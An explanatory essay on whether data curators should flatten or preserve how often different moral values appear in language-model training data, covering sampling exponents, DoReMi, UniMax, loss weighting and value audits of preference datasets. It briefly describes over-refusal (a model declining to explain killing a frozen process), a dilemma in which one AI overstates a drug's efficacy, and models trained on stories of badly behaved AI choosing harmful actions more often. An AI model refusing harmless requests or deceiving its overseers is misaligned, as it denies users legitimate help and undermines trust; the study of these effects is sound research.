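# Flattening or Preserving the Natural Frequencies of Values in Training Data

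## What is being flattened or preserved?

Some values come up far more often than others in the text that language models learn from. The people who prepare the data can preserve these natural frequencies, or they can flatten them by changing the mix so that each value gets closer to equal coverage. Both options concern value-laden data, meaning training texts or preference labels that express, apply or weigh some norm. The dispute is over whether flattening changes a model's moral judgments, that is, which norms it puts first and in which situations it brings them up.

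In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 such texts, 90,000 are about honesty, 9,000 about avoiding harm, 900 about fairness and 100 about loyalty. Real collections are lopsided too, but their natural frequencies differ. A collection of soldiers' memoirs would presumably have a larger share of texts about loyalty, and a law library a larger share about fairness.

### The sampling exponent

A curator who draws texts at random from this corpus gets 900 about honesty for every one about loyalty. The usual way to change that is to raise each count to a power before turning the counts into probabilities:

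$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{a}}{\sum_j n_j^{a}}$$

Here n is the number of texts about a value, p is the chance that the next training text is drawn from them, and a is the sampling exponent. Setting a = 1 leaves the shares unchanged, while a = 0 turns every count into 1, so all the values get the same share. With a = 0.5 the curator takes square roots, which gives 300, 94.9, 30 and 10. Dividing each by their total, 434.9, gives the shares in the second row below.

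| Exponent | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Appearances of each loyalty text in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 7% | 2% | 23 |
| 0.3 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% | 69 |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 250 |

The exponent reduces the 900-to-1 ratio between honesty and loyalty to 30 to 1 at a = 0.5 and to roughly 8 to 1 at a = 0.3.

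Most of the practical experience with this formula comes from languages, where English or Mandarin is the common category, as honesty is among values. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) applies it to recordings of Chinese dialects. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an exponent of 0.3 to train models on up to 200 languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses a different notation, writing the exponent as 1 divided by a "temperature", so an exponent of 0.5 is a temperature of 2.

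The last column of the table shows the downside of flattening. At a = 0, 25,000 draws come from only 100 loyalty texts, so each text appears 250 times on average. Honesty falls from 90,000 draws to 25,000, and at least 65,000 honesty texts never appear. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* warns that uniform sampling of very small sets risks overfitting, where a model memorises examples instead of learning what they have in common.

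Repeats are also worth less than new material. Dag and colleagues count the first pass over a text in full and discount each later pass more heavily. In their formula, U unique texts seen R extra times are worth U + (U/r)(1 − e^(−rR)), where r sets how fast repetition loses value. If r were 0.1, 250 viewings of 100 loyalty texts would be worth about 1,100 texts seen once, rather than 25,000. On their largest model, this correction cut the error in predicting performance from 0.316 to 0.173. They were measuring how well models predict text in each language, so the figures don't carry over to values. The basic problem of too few originals does, because repeating a few texts until each value has an equal share of the data doesn't provide equal evidence for each value.

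### Where and how curators rebalance

At several stages of training, curators can choose how much to flatten the natural frequencies of values. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge and mixed body of text. Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as an intermediate phase with more specialised data, shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the kind a judge preferred over the kind the judge rejected.

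The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, before fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each stage also has its own natural frequencies. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which borrowed much of the Olmo recipe, examples about safety made up about 7 percent of the fine-tuning conversations and just under 10 percent of the preference pairs. So a claim that someone "balanced the data" is incomplete unless it specifies the stage. A curator can give every value the same number of preference pairs while the ratio in the pretraining text stays at 900 to 1.

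There are four main ways to rebalance the data. One is resampling, which the exponent controls and which draws some texts more often and others less. Resampling can also be done without a formula. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, for example, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found far too many toxic and sexually explicit situations in their source and cut them to 5 percent of the data.

Loss weights change how much each text counts when the training procedure adds up the model's errors, without changing how often the text is drawn. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes this as the more common approach when the weights are supposed to change during training, because adjusting every batch to new proportions is awkward. On average, doubling a text's weight pushes the model the same way as showing the text twice, and neither creates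 new examples.

Filtering removes some texts and so raises the share of those that remain. Tice and colleagues removed documents that discussed AI systems, about 9 percent of their pretraining data, and filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept.

Synthetic addition means writing new texts, now usually with another language model. The same team generated almost 15 million of them. This avoids the 250 repetitions, but someone who orders 24,900 new texts about loyalty has to decide how loyalty fares in them, which setting the exponent doesn't require.

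### How often a value comes up, and how it fares

A count of texts about honesty leaves out what the texts conclude. Suppose an advice columnist has an archive of 1,000 letters and replies.

- **Topic share** is how often a value is at issue. A reader got too much change from a cashier and wonders whether to go back. Letters of this sort, where honesty is at stake, number 200, so the topic share of honesty is 20 percent.
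- **Verdict share** is how often the value is upheld when it is at issue. The columnist tells the reader to return the money, and recommends the honest course in 182 of the 200 letters, which is 91 percent.
- **Conflict outcome** is which value wins, and how often, when two of them pull apart in the same case. A friend wants the reader to cover for them with their boss. Ten letters set honesty against loyalty like this, and honesty wins in two of them.

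Now suppose that loyalty is at issue in only 20 letters, including those ten, and that a curator wants it to come up as often as honesty. Copying the loyalty letters also copies the honesty in half of them, so it takes 19 copies of each before the two values both appear 380 times. The topic shares are then equal. None of the advice has changed, so the conflict outcome is the same, with honesty still winning two clashes in ten. But the verdict share of honesty drops from 91 percent to 57, because the mix holds so many more copies of the cases where honesty lost. Clashes between the two values also rise from 1 percent of the archive to 14 percent of the training mix.

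A curator can also hold the topic fixed and reverse the verdicts, as Tice and colleagues more or less did. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters and added about 1 percent synthetic text on AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one version the AI in the text took the harmful option, and in another it behaved well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. The model without additions picked the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised that to 51 percent, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. On scenarios that had no matching documents, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones still cut the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent. Both versions added practically the same amount of text, so topic share alone can't explain the different results.

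Existing datasets capture part of this distinction, though none of their labels match it exactly. Sorensen and colleagues label whether a value is relevant to an act separately from whether it supports or opposes the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant. The labels don't record which value should take priority.

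In Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a shared task, research teams identify which values a text refers to and then whether those values are attained. Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, gives two examples about victims' families who want justice. The label for relatives who meet and campaign is "attained", and the label for relatives who hoped for justice and never got it is "constrained". The second family plainly cares about justice no less than the first. The labels record what happened in the world, not whether the writer upholds the value, so reading them as verdict shares would be a mistake.

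A dataset's design can also separate the three quantities. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value affects its other values. They started from 66 values in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, and collected 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49. They dropped the other 17 because public preference data had too few examples of them, so coverage was equal across the 49 values and zero for the rest. In every pair, the preferred answer followed the value more closely, so all the verdicts favored the value. For conflict outcomes, they needed separate test cases, each with a scenario, two actions, and two values that recommend different actions.

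### Which norms matter most, and when a norm applies

Flattening may affect which value a model chooses when two clash, such as honesty and loyalty, and how reliably it makes that choice (priority). It may also affect the situations in which the model treats a norm as relevant at all (scope).

A model can weigh values sensibly and still misjudge when they apply. For example, someone asks how to kill a process that has frozen their computer, and the model declines because the request sounds violent. This is over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The model need not rank safety too high to make this mistake. It may balance real dangers against real benefits well but see a danger where there is none. A model can also miss a value that is at stake. It might put honesty first in any open clash but fail to notice that a flattering summary raises a question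 of honesty.

The columnist's archive shows why flattening might affect priority and scope differently. The copying changed how often loyalty came up, which is evidence about scope, but it did not change the outcomes of conflicts, which seem to be the natural evidence about priority. Experiments are needed to test whether models actually separate the two kinds of evidence when they learn.

### How researchers measure value priority

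Researchers mostly measure which values a model prioritizes by making it choose between them. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI that monitors research finds that another AI has overstated how well an experimental drug works. Reporting the deception serves truthfulness, while going along with it serves collaboration and protects dying children who need the drug. Another language model lists the values behind each action and sorts them into 16 classes. If the model under test reports the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over both collaboration and protection.

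The wins and losses determine each value's Elo rating. In this system, also used in chess, beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The ratings rank the values from 1 to 16. Values that often support the same action share their wins and losses, so the ranking can't fully separate them.

A model's stated ranking of values can differ from the ranking implied by its choices. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 16 values in the abstract, both placed privacy 14th, but both placed it first in their choices. Across all the values, the two rankings were if anything slightly opposed, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.32.

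Choices are probably the better guide to behaviour, but forcing a choice makes models look more decided than they are. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models two extra options, "equal preference" and "depends". Some models took a neutral option in nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions to build a complete ranking. Rankings also vary by setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the same models across deployment contexts and found that about 61 percent of ranked outcomes changed position between at least two of them.

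Researchers also have to choose which values to set against each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 pairs from a psychological theory that arranges ten basic values in a circle, with conflicting values such as power and universalism on opposite sides. Chiu and colleagues started from situations that worry AI safety researchers. There is no reason to expect the two methods to produce the same ranking. An experiment on flattening therefore has to give the model trained on natural shares and the model trained on flat shares the same dilemmas, answer options and setting. Otherwise a difference in rank may come from the test rather than the training data.

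## What do natural frequencies of values look like, and do they track importance?

The corpus in the last section, with 900 texts about honesty for every one about loyalty, is imaginary. Real counts come mostly from preference data, which is small enough for researchers to label. They matter to the dispute because the simplest reason to preserve natural frequencies is that they seem to reflect what people care about.

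### Values in preference data

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three datasets from 2021 to 2023, so its figures describe early public data and may not reflect what AI companies train on now. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot answers and a person's choice between them. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons contains answers that a model wrote using a web browser. Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers from GPT-4.

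To decide which values to look for, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value". They kept 120 of more than 2,300 articles and sorted the main value of each into seven categories, which they acknowledge lean Western. Five researchers then read 6,501 items from HH-RLHF and assigned each to one category. They agreed closely on a trial batch of 200, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

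| Category | Share of the 6,501 items | Share without the first two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | 29.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 9.7% |

The natural frequency of a value depends on what the person counting considers a value. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, while a question about how to buy a slave, with the reply "Are you sure you want to do that?", counts as justice and rights. Most people wouldn't call the vaccine question a moral one. Leaving out the two information categories, as the last column does, triples the share of justice and rights without changing any item.

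Obi and colleagues next trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in each, making up 78 percent of WebGPT, 67 percent of Alpaca GPT-4 and 34 percent of HH-RLHF. The least common was justice and rights, at 0.04, 0.17 and 1.76 percent respectively.

The ranking of the values is more believable than the percentages, and the smallest percentages deserve little trust. In WebGPT, 0.04 percent is about 8 items out of 19,578. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, they found 84 percent correct, and errors at that rate could easily create or hide eight items. Even in HH-RLHF, the classifier's figure for justice is 1.76 percent, not much more than half of the 3.12 percent in the hand-labelled sample. A curator who weighted each value by the inverse of its count would weight justice 1.8 times as heavily using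 the classifier's figure as using the hand-labelled one.

The audit also measures only each topic's share of the data. In HH-RLHF, justice makes up 1.76 percent of the answers that people chose and 1.76 percent of those they rejected, as expected, because both answers in a pair respond to the same request. These figures don't show whether the chosen answers upheld justice, and some did not. Obi and colleagues found one that went along with a user who wanted to make society "less beneficial to women". Their main worry is that so few examples can't cover the different forms justice takes, though they don't think the imbalance is necessarily harmful in itself.

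A newer count comes closer to measuring verdict share. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) pooled HH-RLHF with three other preference datasets and had a language model list the values in every answer. For each of 15 selected values, they counted the pairs in which only one answer expressed it. Empathy had 66,509 such pairs, honesty 31,483, fairness 12,418 and justice 3,590. Honesty came up more often than fairness or justice, but the answer that expressed it was preferred in only 45 percent of its pairs, compared with 51 percent for fairness and 52 percent for justice. One possible reason is that the honesty label covers answers in which the assistant mentions its own limitations, and people may prefer answers that simply do the task.

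These counts are rough too. Human checkers confirmed the label in 84 percent of the honesty examples they saw but only 38 percent of the empathy examples. Applying those rates to the totals gives about 26,000 pairs for honesty and 25,000 for empathy, which eliminates empathy's two-to-one lead. Liu and colleagues used the same four datasets and two more, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. For each value, a language model estimated the probability that a judge who held that value would prefer one answer, the other or neither.

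The evidence for pretraining text is indirect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly models represent five kinds of moral concern after pretraining alone. Authority had the strongest representation, with a median score of 0.39, and loyalty the weakest, with 0.24. The gap may reflect how often each concern appears in web text, but it may also reflect how distinctive each concern's vocabulary is, so the scores don't measure each concern's share of the text.

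### Values in conversations and in daily life

Requests from users produce a different distribution. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgment. Claude models then listed the values in each conversation. The assistant expressed helpfulness in 23.4 percent of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Most values were rare, with three quarters of the 3,307 distinct values each occurring less than 0.04 percent of the time.

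The distribution of users' own values looked flatter than the AI's. The most common value was authenticity, in 3.8 percent of conversations, followed by efficiency in 2.6 percent. Part of the contrast comes from the method, since Huang and colleagues counted values that the AI only implied but, to protect privacy, counted users' values only when they were stated. Users expressed authenticity most often in tasks involving marketing content, fiction and career materials. The count therefore includes people who want an authentic-sounding advertisement as well as people who want to live an authentic life.

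Psychologists have tried to sample moral life directly, which none of the data above does. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported such an act in 28.9 percent of 13,240 responses. Care or harm accounted for 50.6 percent of these events, fairness for 13.9 percent, honesty for 12.8 percent, loyalty for 4.8 percent and liberty for 3.3 percent. Liberals mentioned fairness, honesty and liberty more often than conservatives did, while conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity more often.

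Asking people about morality may prompt them to see more of it in their conversations. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) compared people's beliefs about how they talk with recordings of everyday conversations. People guessed that about 21.5 percent of their daily talk touched on morality. But moral content appeared in only 4.7 percent of 50,961 snippets that an app recorded at random moments from 542 people, and in 2.2 percent of 111,886 private Facebook posts.

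The mix of moral concerns also changed with the medium. Care was the most common concern in recorded speech, while fairness and cheating were the most common on Facebook. Purity came up more often than fairness in speech, largely because of one group that wore the recorder before and after a meditation programme. The recorded groups also included breast cancer patients with their partners, and people who had recently separated from a spouse, so they hardly represent the general population.

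| Source | What the percentages are shares of | Most common value | Fairness or justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral events in daily life | Reported moral and immoral events | Care or harm, 50.6% | 13.9% |
| Private Facebook posts | Posts with moral content | Fairness or cheating, 47.5% | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF, hand count | All labelled items | Information seeking, 37.0% | 3.1% |
| WebGPT, classifier | All items | Wisdom and knowledge, 78.2% | 0.04% |
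| Claude's side of conversations | Conversations that called for judgment | Helpfulness, 23.4% | No single label above 5.3% |

Different definitions explain a good part of the spread in the last column, but not all of it, because Atari and colleagues used much the same coding scheme for speech and for Facebook and still found a different value to be the most common in each.

Annotators' choices add another distribution, that of what people reward. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares the traits that voters favoured in several preference datasets. Users of a general chatbot arena, who judge competing answers to their own requests, showed almost no preference for answers that were less harmful or included ethical considerations, whereas voters in the other datasets favoured such answers.

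Some of these votes may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Fairness is very rare in WebGPT but is the most common value in the moral posts on Facebook, so a curator has no single natural frequency of fairness to preserve.

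### The argument from frequency to importance

A defender of natural frequencies can accept all this, pick one source as the right one (people's own writing, perhaps) and argue as follows:

1. People talk and write more about what they care about more.
2. The shares in the dataset show how much people talk and write about each value.
3. So the shares show how much people care about each value.
4. A model should give each value the weight that people give it.
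5. So curators should leave the shares alone.

The counts bear on the first three lines of the argument. The conclusion also assumes that a model weights values by their share of the data, which experiments would have to test. Whether a model should copy the weights people give to values at all is an ethical question.

In much of the data above, a value's share doesn't show how much people talk about it. Arora and colleagues describe one of their four sources, PKU-SafeRLHF, as a dataset whose annotation was designed to elicit safety and harmlessness, so its share of harm reflects what its makers wanted to collect. Knowledge is common in WebGPT because the dataset is a collection of questions and answers. Near-copies of the same text can also raise a value's count without anyone having cared about it more. Shares most plausibly show what people talk about when the talk or writing was unprompted,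 as in the recordings and the Facebook posts.

The link between talking and caring is more plausible. Atari and colleagues endorse a version of it, pointing out that people talk more about food and relationships than about the price of shoelaces, and that this is no accident. But their results cast doubt on it. They cite cross-cultural research that places moral values at the top of people's priorities, but they find moral content in fewer than one in twenty snippets of speech. They take seriously the possibility that morality matters less in everyday life than scholars suppose. They also say that people don't voice all their moral thoughts, and that talk is a poor measure of conduct. The recordings can't show which explanation is right.

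### What people leave unsaid

What people write is known to misrepresent how common things are. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted mentions of ordinary facts and events in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so a program that judged how common events are by counting words would rank murder above breathing. The text describes people as late 369,000 times and as on time 24,000 times. It mentions a person's eyes almost 400 times as often as a person's spleen, although nearly everyone has both.

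They call this mismatch reporting bias and attribute it to speakers trying to be informative, which leads them to leave out what the listener already knows or can work out. People don't usually say, for example, that they paid for a book and then owned it. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence.

Gordon and Van Durme wrote about facts, but the same pressure should apply to norms, so a norm can be rare in text because it is universal. Few readers ask an advice columnist whether they may push a stranger in front of a train, since they all know the answer. They ask whether to cover for a friend at work. The column's archive then contains plenty about loyalty and honesty and almost nothing about killing strangers, even though the norm against killing them is the one readers agree on most and would least like to see broken.

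Some studies of values hint at this. Atari and colleagues suggest that in societies with strict norms, where everyone expects good behaviour, people may mention only the violations. Hofmann and colleagues found that people were more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act as about a moral one. Arora and colleagues think the people who checked their labels overlooked empathy in chatbot answers because they expect it from every chatbot.

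Because of reporting bias, we can't infer that a rare value is unimportant. But reporting bias isn't a good argument for flattening, because people also leave out trivial things, such as a scratch on someone's left arm (Gordon and Van Durme's example). The long tail in Claude's conversations includes both "filial piety" and "architectural clarity". Equal coverage for every value would boost both, and a curator can't tell from the counts which one deserves it.

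Text can imply a norm that people seldom state. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks. Similarly, an apology for arriving late presupposes that people ought to be on time. A count of texts that openly discuss punctuality would miss that apology.

Models seem to pick up many norms that a prompt leaves unstated. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during preference training, on short stories with two possible actions, one that followed a social norm and one that broke it. They withheld the norm, on the grounds that real-world norms are rarely stated. Five leading reward models still scored the norm-following action higher in 88 to 95 percent of cases. The test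 can't show whether the models learned these norms from explicit statements or from traces. If they learned many of them from traces, the explicit texts that auditors count are only part of the evidence a model gets about a value, and a curator who rebalances those texts leaves the rest at its old frequency.

### What repeated attention does show

Some reporting bias helps the case for preserving natural frequencies, because it carries information about what people care about. Gordon and Van Durme also propose that the more people value something, the more they report it, even when it is unsurprising. For example, reports of a forest fire in California cover the people hurt and the homes lost, with little about the chipmunks.

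The number of times a value comes up in text is roughly the number of occasions on which it is at stake, multiplied by the chance that someone writes about such an occasion. Only the second factor is a useful sign of how much people care about the value, and it also depends on how surprising the occasion is.

Gordon and Van Durme's figures for crashes show that a rare event can get far more mentions per occurrence than a common one. In 2006 the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes, 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. Dividing the mentions in web text by these numbers gives 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and about 7,300 per plane crash. The text covers more than one year and one country, so the absolute rates mean little, but the contrast between them is enormous. People find a plane crash more worth writing about, presumably because it can kill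 many people at once and because it is unusual. Car crashes still have the most mentions in total because there are so many of them.

Raw counts of values also mix how much people care about a value with how often it comes up. Honesty came up in 12.8 percent of the moral events that Hofmann and colleagues collected, and loyalty in 4.8 percent. People may have more occasions to be honest or dishonest, or they may notice dishonesty more readily. To learn anything from this difference about how much people care, a curator would also need to know how often each value was at stake.

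Repeated, unprompted mentions of a value are therefore fair evidence that people care about it, but infrequent mentions are only weak evidence that they don't.

Even strong evidence that people care about a value wouldn't show how they rank it, because a value can come up rarely and still take priority when it does. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3.0 percent of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, typically when the user was seeking harmful or unethical content. In those conversations, values such as harm prevention became prominent and took priority over doing what the user asked. Anthropic trained Claude to behave this way, so the example isn't evidence of what people in general put first. But it does show that helpfulness can be the most frequent value and still give way to a much rarer one when the two conflict.

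## How do curators choose data weights, and what are the weights for?

Curators rarely choose data weights with values in mind. They usually divide a corpus by source or language and look for the mix that makes a model predict text well or score highly on tests. But changing the mix of sources also changes the mix of values. For example, adding court opinions and removing philosophy papers changes which norms appear in the training data.

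### Fixed rules and caps on repetition

Curators can apply the simplest weighting rules without running experiments. These rules range from proportional to uniform sampling, and the sampling exponent determines where a rule falls in that range. None of them directly limits repetition.

UniMax, a method that Chung, Constant and colleagues proposed in 2023 for multilingual training, adds a cap on how many times a category's texts can be repeated. The curator starts with the smallest category and gives each one an equal share of the remaining training budget. If that share would exceed the cap, the category gets only what the cap allows, and the curator divides the rest equally among the larger categories.

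In the imaginary corpus, a cap of ten passes and a budget of 100,000 draws would give the 100 loyalty texts 1,000 draws, instead of the 25,000 they get under uniform sampling. That would leave 33,000 for each of the other three values, but fairness has only 900 texts, so it can use only 9,000. Honesty and avoiding harm would get the remaining 90,000, or 45,000 each. The cap therefore gives equal shares to the values that have enough original text and smaller shares to the rest. Chung and colleagues found that UniMax beat exponent-based sampling on multilingual benchmarks, and that the advantage persisted in larger models.

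### How DoReMi learns its weights

Fixed rules ignore how much a model still has to learn from each category. Learned weights try to take this into account. In the best-known example, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, reweighted the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources whose makers had set the shares by judgment. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mix. Its loss (prediction error) on each source indicates how well a model of that size can learn to predict it.
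2. Start a second model of the same size, the proxy, with equal weights on all the sources.
3. At each training step, subtract the reference model's loss on each source from the proxy's loss. The difference is the excess loss, and negative differences count as zero.
4. Multiply each source's weight by *e* raised to its excess loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Mix in a small amount of equal weighting so that no source disappears.
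5. Update the proxy using the new weights, and repeat from step 3.
6. Average the weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train the large model, with 8 billion parameters, on data drawn in those proportions.

For example, if two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 60 and 40 percent. In symbols, the procedure looks for

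$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{w}\,\sum_i w_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big]$$

where L is the average loss on source i, w its weight, and θ the proxy's parameters. Training changes θ to make the sum small, while the weights change to make it large, so the weight moves towards whichever source the proxy is furthest behind on. The comparison with the reference model matters because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it. Without the comparison, that text would attract weight for no benefit.

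The large model beat one trained on the default mix by an average of 6.5 points across five tests, four of question answering and one of guessing a passage's last word. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8 percent of the computation needed to train the large model.

The model's predictions improved on all 22 sources, even those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, and that replacing some of those examples with ones from the sources in between improves predictions on every source. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) cites a related result by Medvedev and colleagues, in which data from outside the target distribution improved performance within it. So natural shares need not be the best choice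 even for someone who only wants to predict natural text.

DoReMi's new weights also show how much a curator can change the mix of values by accident. The share of PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, rose from 0.27 to 2.7 percent, while the share of FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts, fell from 3.9 to 0.4 percent. These changes came from prediction error alone, without anyone deciding that the model needed more moral philosophy and less law. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected the model's moral judgments.

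### Very different mixes can score about the same

Weights other than DoReMi's can also work well. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy model with a billion parameters, DoReMi raised the weight of a different collection of web text the most. On a second dataset, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights, and two rounds matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the tests.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, criticise DoReMi's weights as unstable. Pretraining usually uses each text only once, so the losses on each batch are noisy, and the weights, which depend on those losses, fluctuate. DoReMi may therefore need to go through most of a corpus before the average of its weights settles.

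Their alternative, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over possible mixes instead of a single set of weights. A small network predicts this distribution from the current loss on each source, and training adjusts it towards mixes that reduce error on separate validation text. The search used about one eighty-seventh of DoReMi's computation. Yuan and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on several mixes of 17 Pile sources and evaluated them on 13 tests.

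| How the mix was chosen | Main web crawl | Wikipedia | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByDoRe | 59% | 31% | 48.50 |
| RegMix, which fits a formula to many small training runs | 87% | 2% | 48.22 |
| DoReMi | 61% | 7% | 47.94 |
| Web crawl only | 100% | 0% | 47.83 |

The four mixes' test scores differ by less than a point, although Wikipedia's share ranges from nothing to almost a third. All four beat a hand-set mix, which scored 45.75. At this scale, a curator who cared about the frequencies of values could probably choose among these mixes on that basis and lose little accuracy.

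Of the 13 tests, Social IQA, whose questions are about everyday social situations, comes closest to covering norms. Its scores ranged only from 38.1 to 40.6 percent across all the data mixes compared. The test measures whether a model understands social situations, not whether it would put honesty before loyalty.

All these methods use small models or small samples to choose weights for larger ones, and this can fail. Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of some sources reversed when they used ten times as much data. When they made computer code and company emails the target, RegMix scored 33.2, below the hand-set mix's 37.7.

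### Weights on the loss can fade

Resampling and loss weights have the same average effect on a model's updates, but Yuan and colleagues got lower validation error from resampling, probably because loss weights make the updates noisier. For example, if web text fills one seventeenth of each batch but carries 59 percent of the weight, most of each update depends on a few texts.

A more basic problem is that loss weights can lose their effect in networks large enough to fit their training data. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained deep classifiers with heavier weights on some classes. The weights changed the classifiers' decisions early in training, but the effect shrank with each pass over the data. This makes sense, because a weight multiplies an example's error, and once the error is almost zero, multiplying it by ten changes very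 little. Some standard techniques, such as penalising large parameters, restored part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton pointed out that this gives practitioners no principled way to get the weighting they want.

In a later reply, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argued that the weights lose their effect because the usual losses shrink exponentially as a classifier grows more confident. Losses that shrink more slowly kept the weights effective, even in networks that fit their training data perfectly.

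For values, the risk seems greatest in preference training, where a large model may train on a small set of pairs several times. A curator could give the loyalty pairs ten times the weight and end up with nearly the same model. Copying the pairs might not avoid this, since copies act like weights on average. The risk is lower in pretraining, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly and most of the text appears only once.

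### Does skewed data help a model learn?

Natural data usually has a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones. Some researchers think this skew itself helps models learn. If they are right, curators have a reason to preserve natural frequencies that doesn't depend on what people care about.

Pan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), using 400,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer, which the researchers wrote into sentences using varied templates. In one dataset, everyone appeared equally often. In the others, frequency followed a power law, so a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. The researchers trained models with 3 million to 253 million parameters on this data.

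With skewed data, larger models made steadily smaller errors. The smallest models learned about only the most common people, and larger ones added rarer people. With uniform data, models below a critical size learned almost nothing about anyone. As model size passed that point, the error fell sharply and then levelled off. This pattern appears when comparing models of different sizes, not over the course of one model's training. Because models below the critical size could still learn about the common people from skewed data, Pan and colleagues think skew can be an advantage when capacity is limited.

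They explain the results by treating the model as a limited memory. If item i has share p and gets m units of memory, the best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,D_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le C$$

where D is the error that remains on an item and C is the total memory. The same calculation can illustrate the imaginary corpus, on the assumption that each unit of memory halves the error on any value. With natural shares and 12 units, the best split gives honesty 7.3 units, avoiding harm 4.0, fairness 0.7 and loyalty none. Loyalty gets nothing until the total passes about 19.5. With equal shares, each value gets 3 units.

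The theory used to argue for skew also implies a drawback, since a model with limited memory doesn't learn rare items at all. One of Pan and colleagues' models, with 7.2 million parameters, consistently got facts wrong if they appeared fewer than 508 times in the data, however many passes it made.

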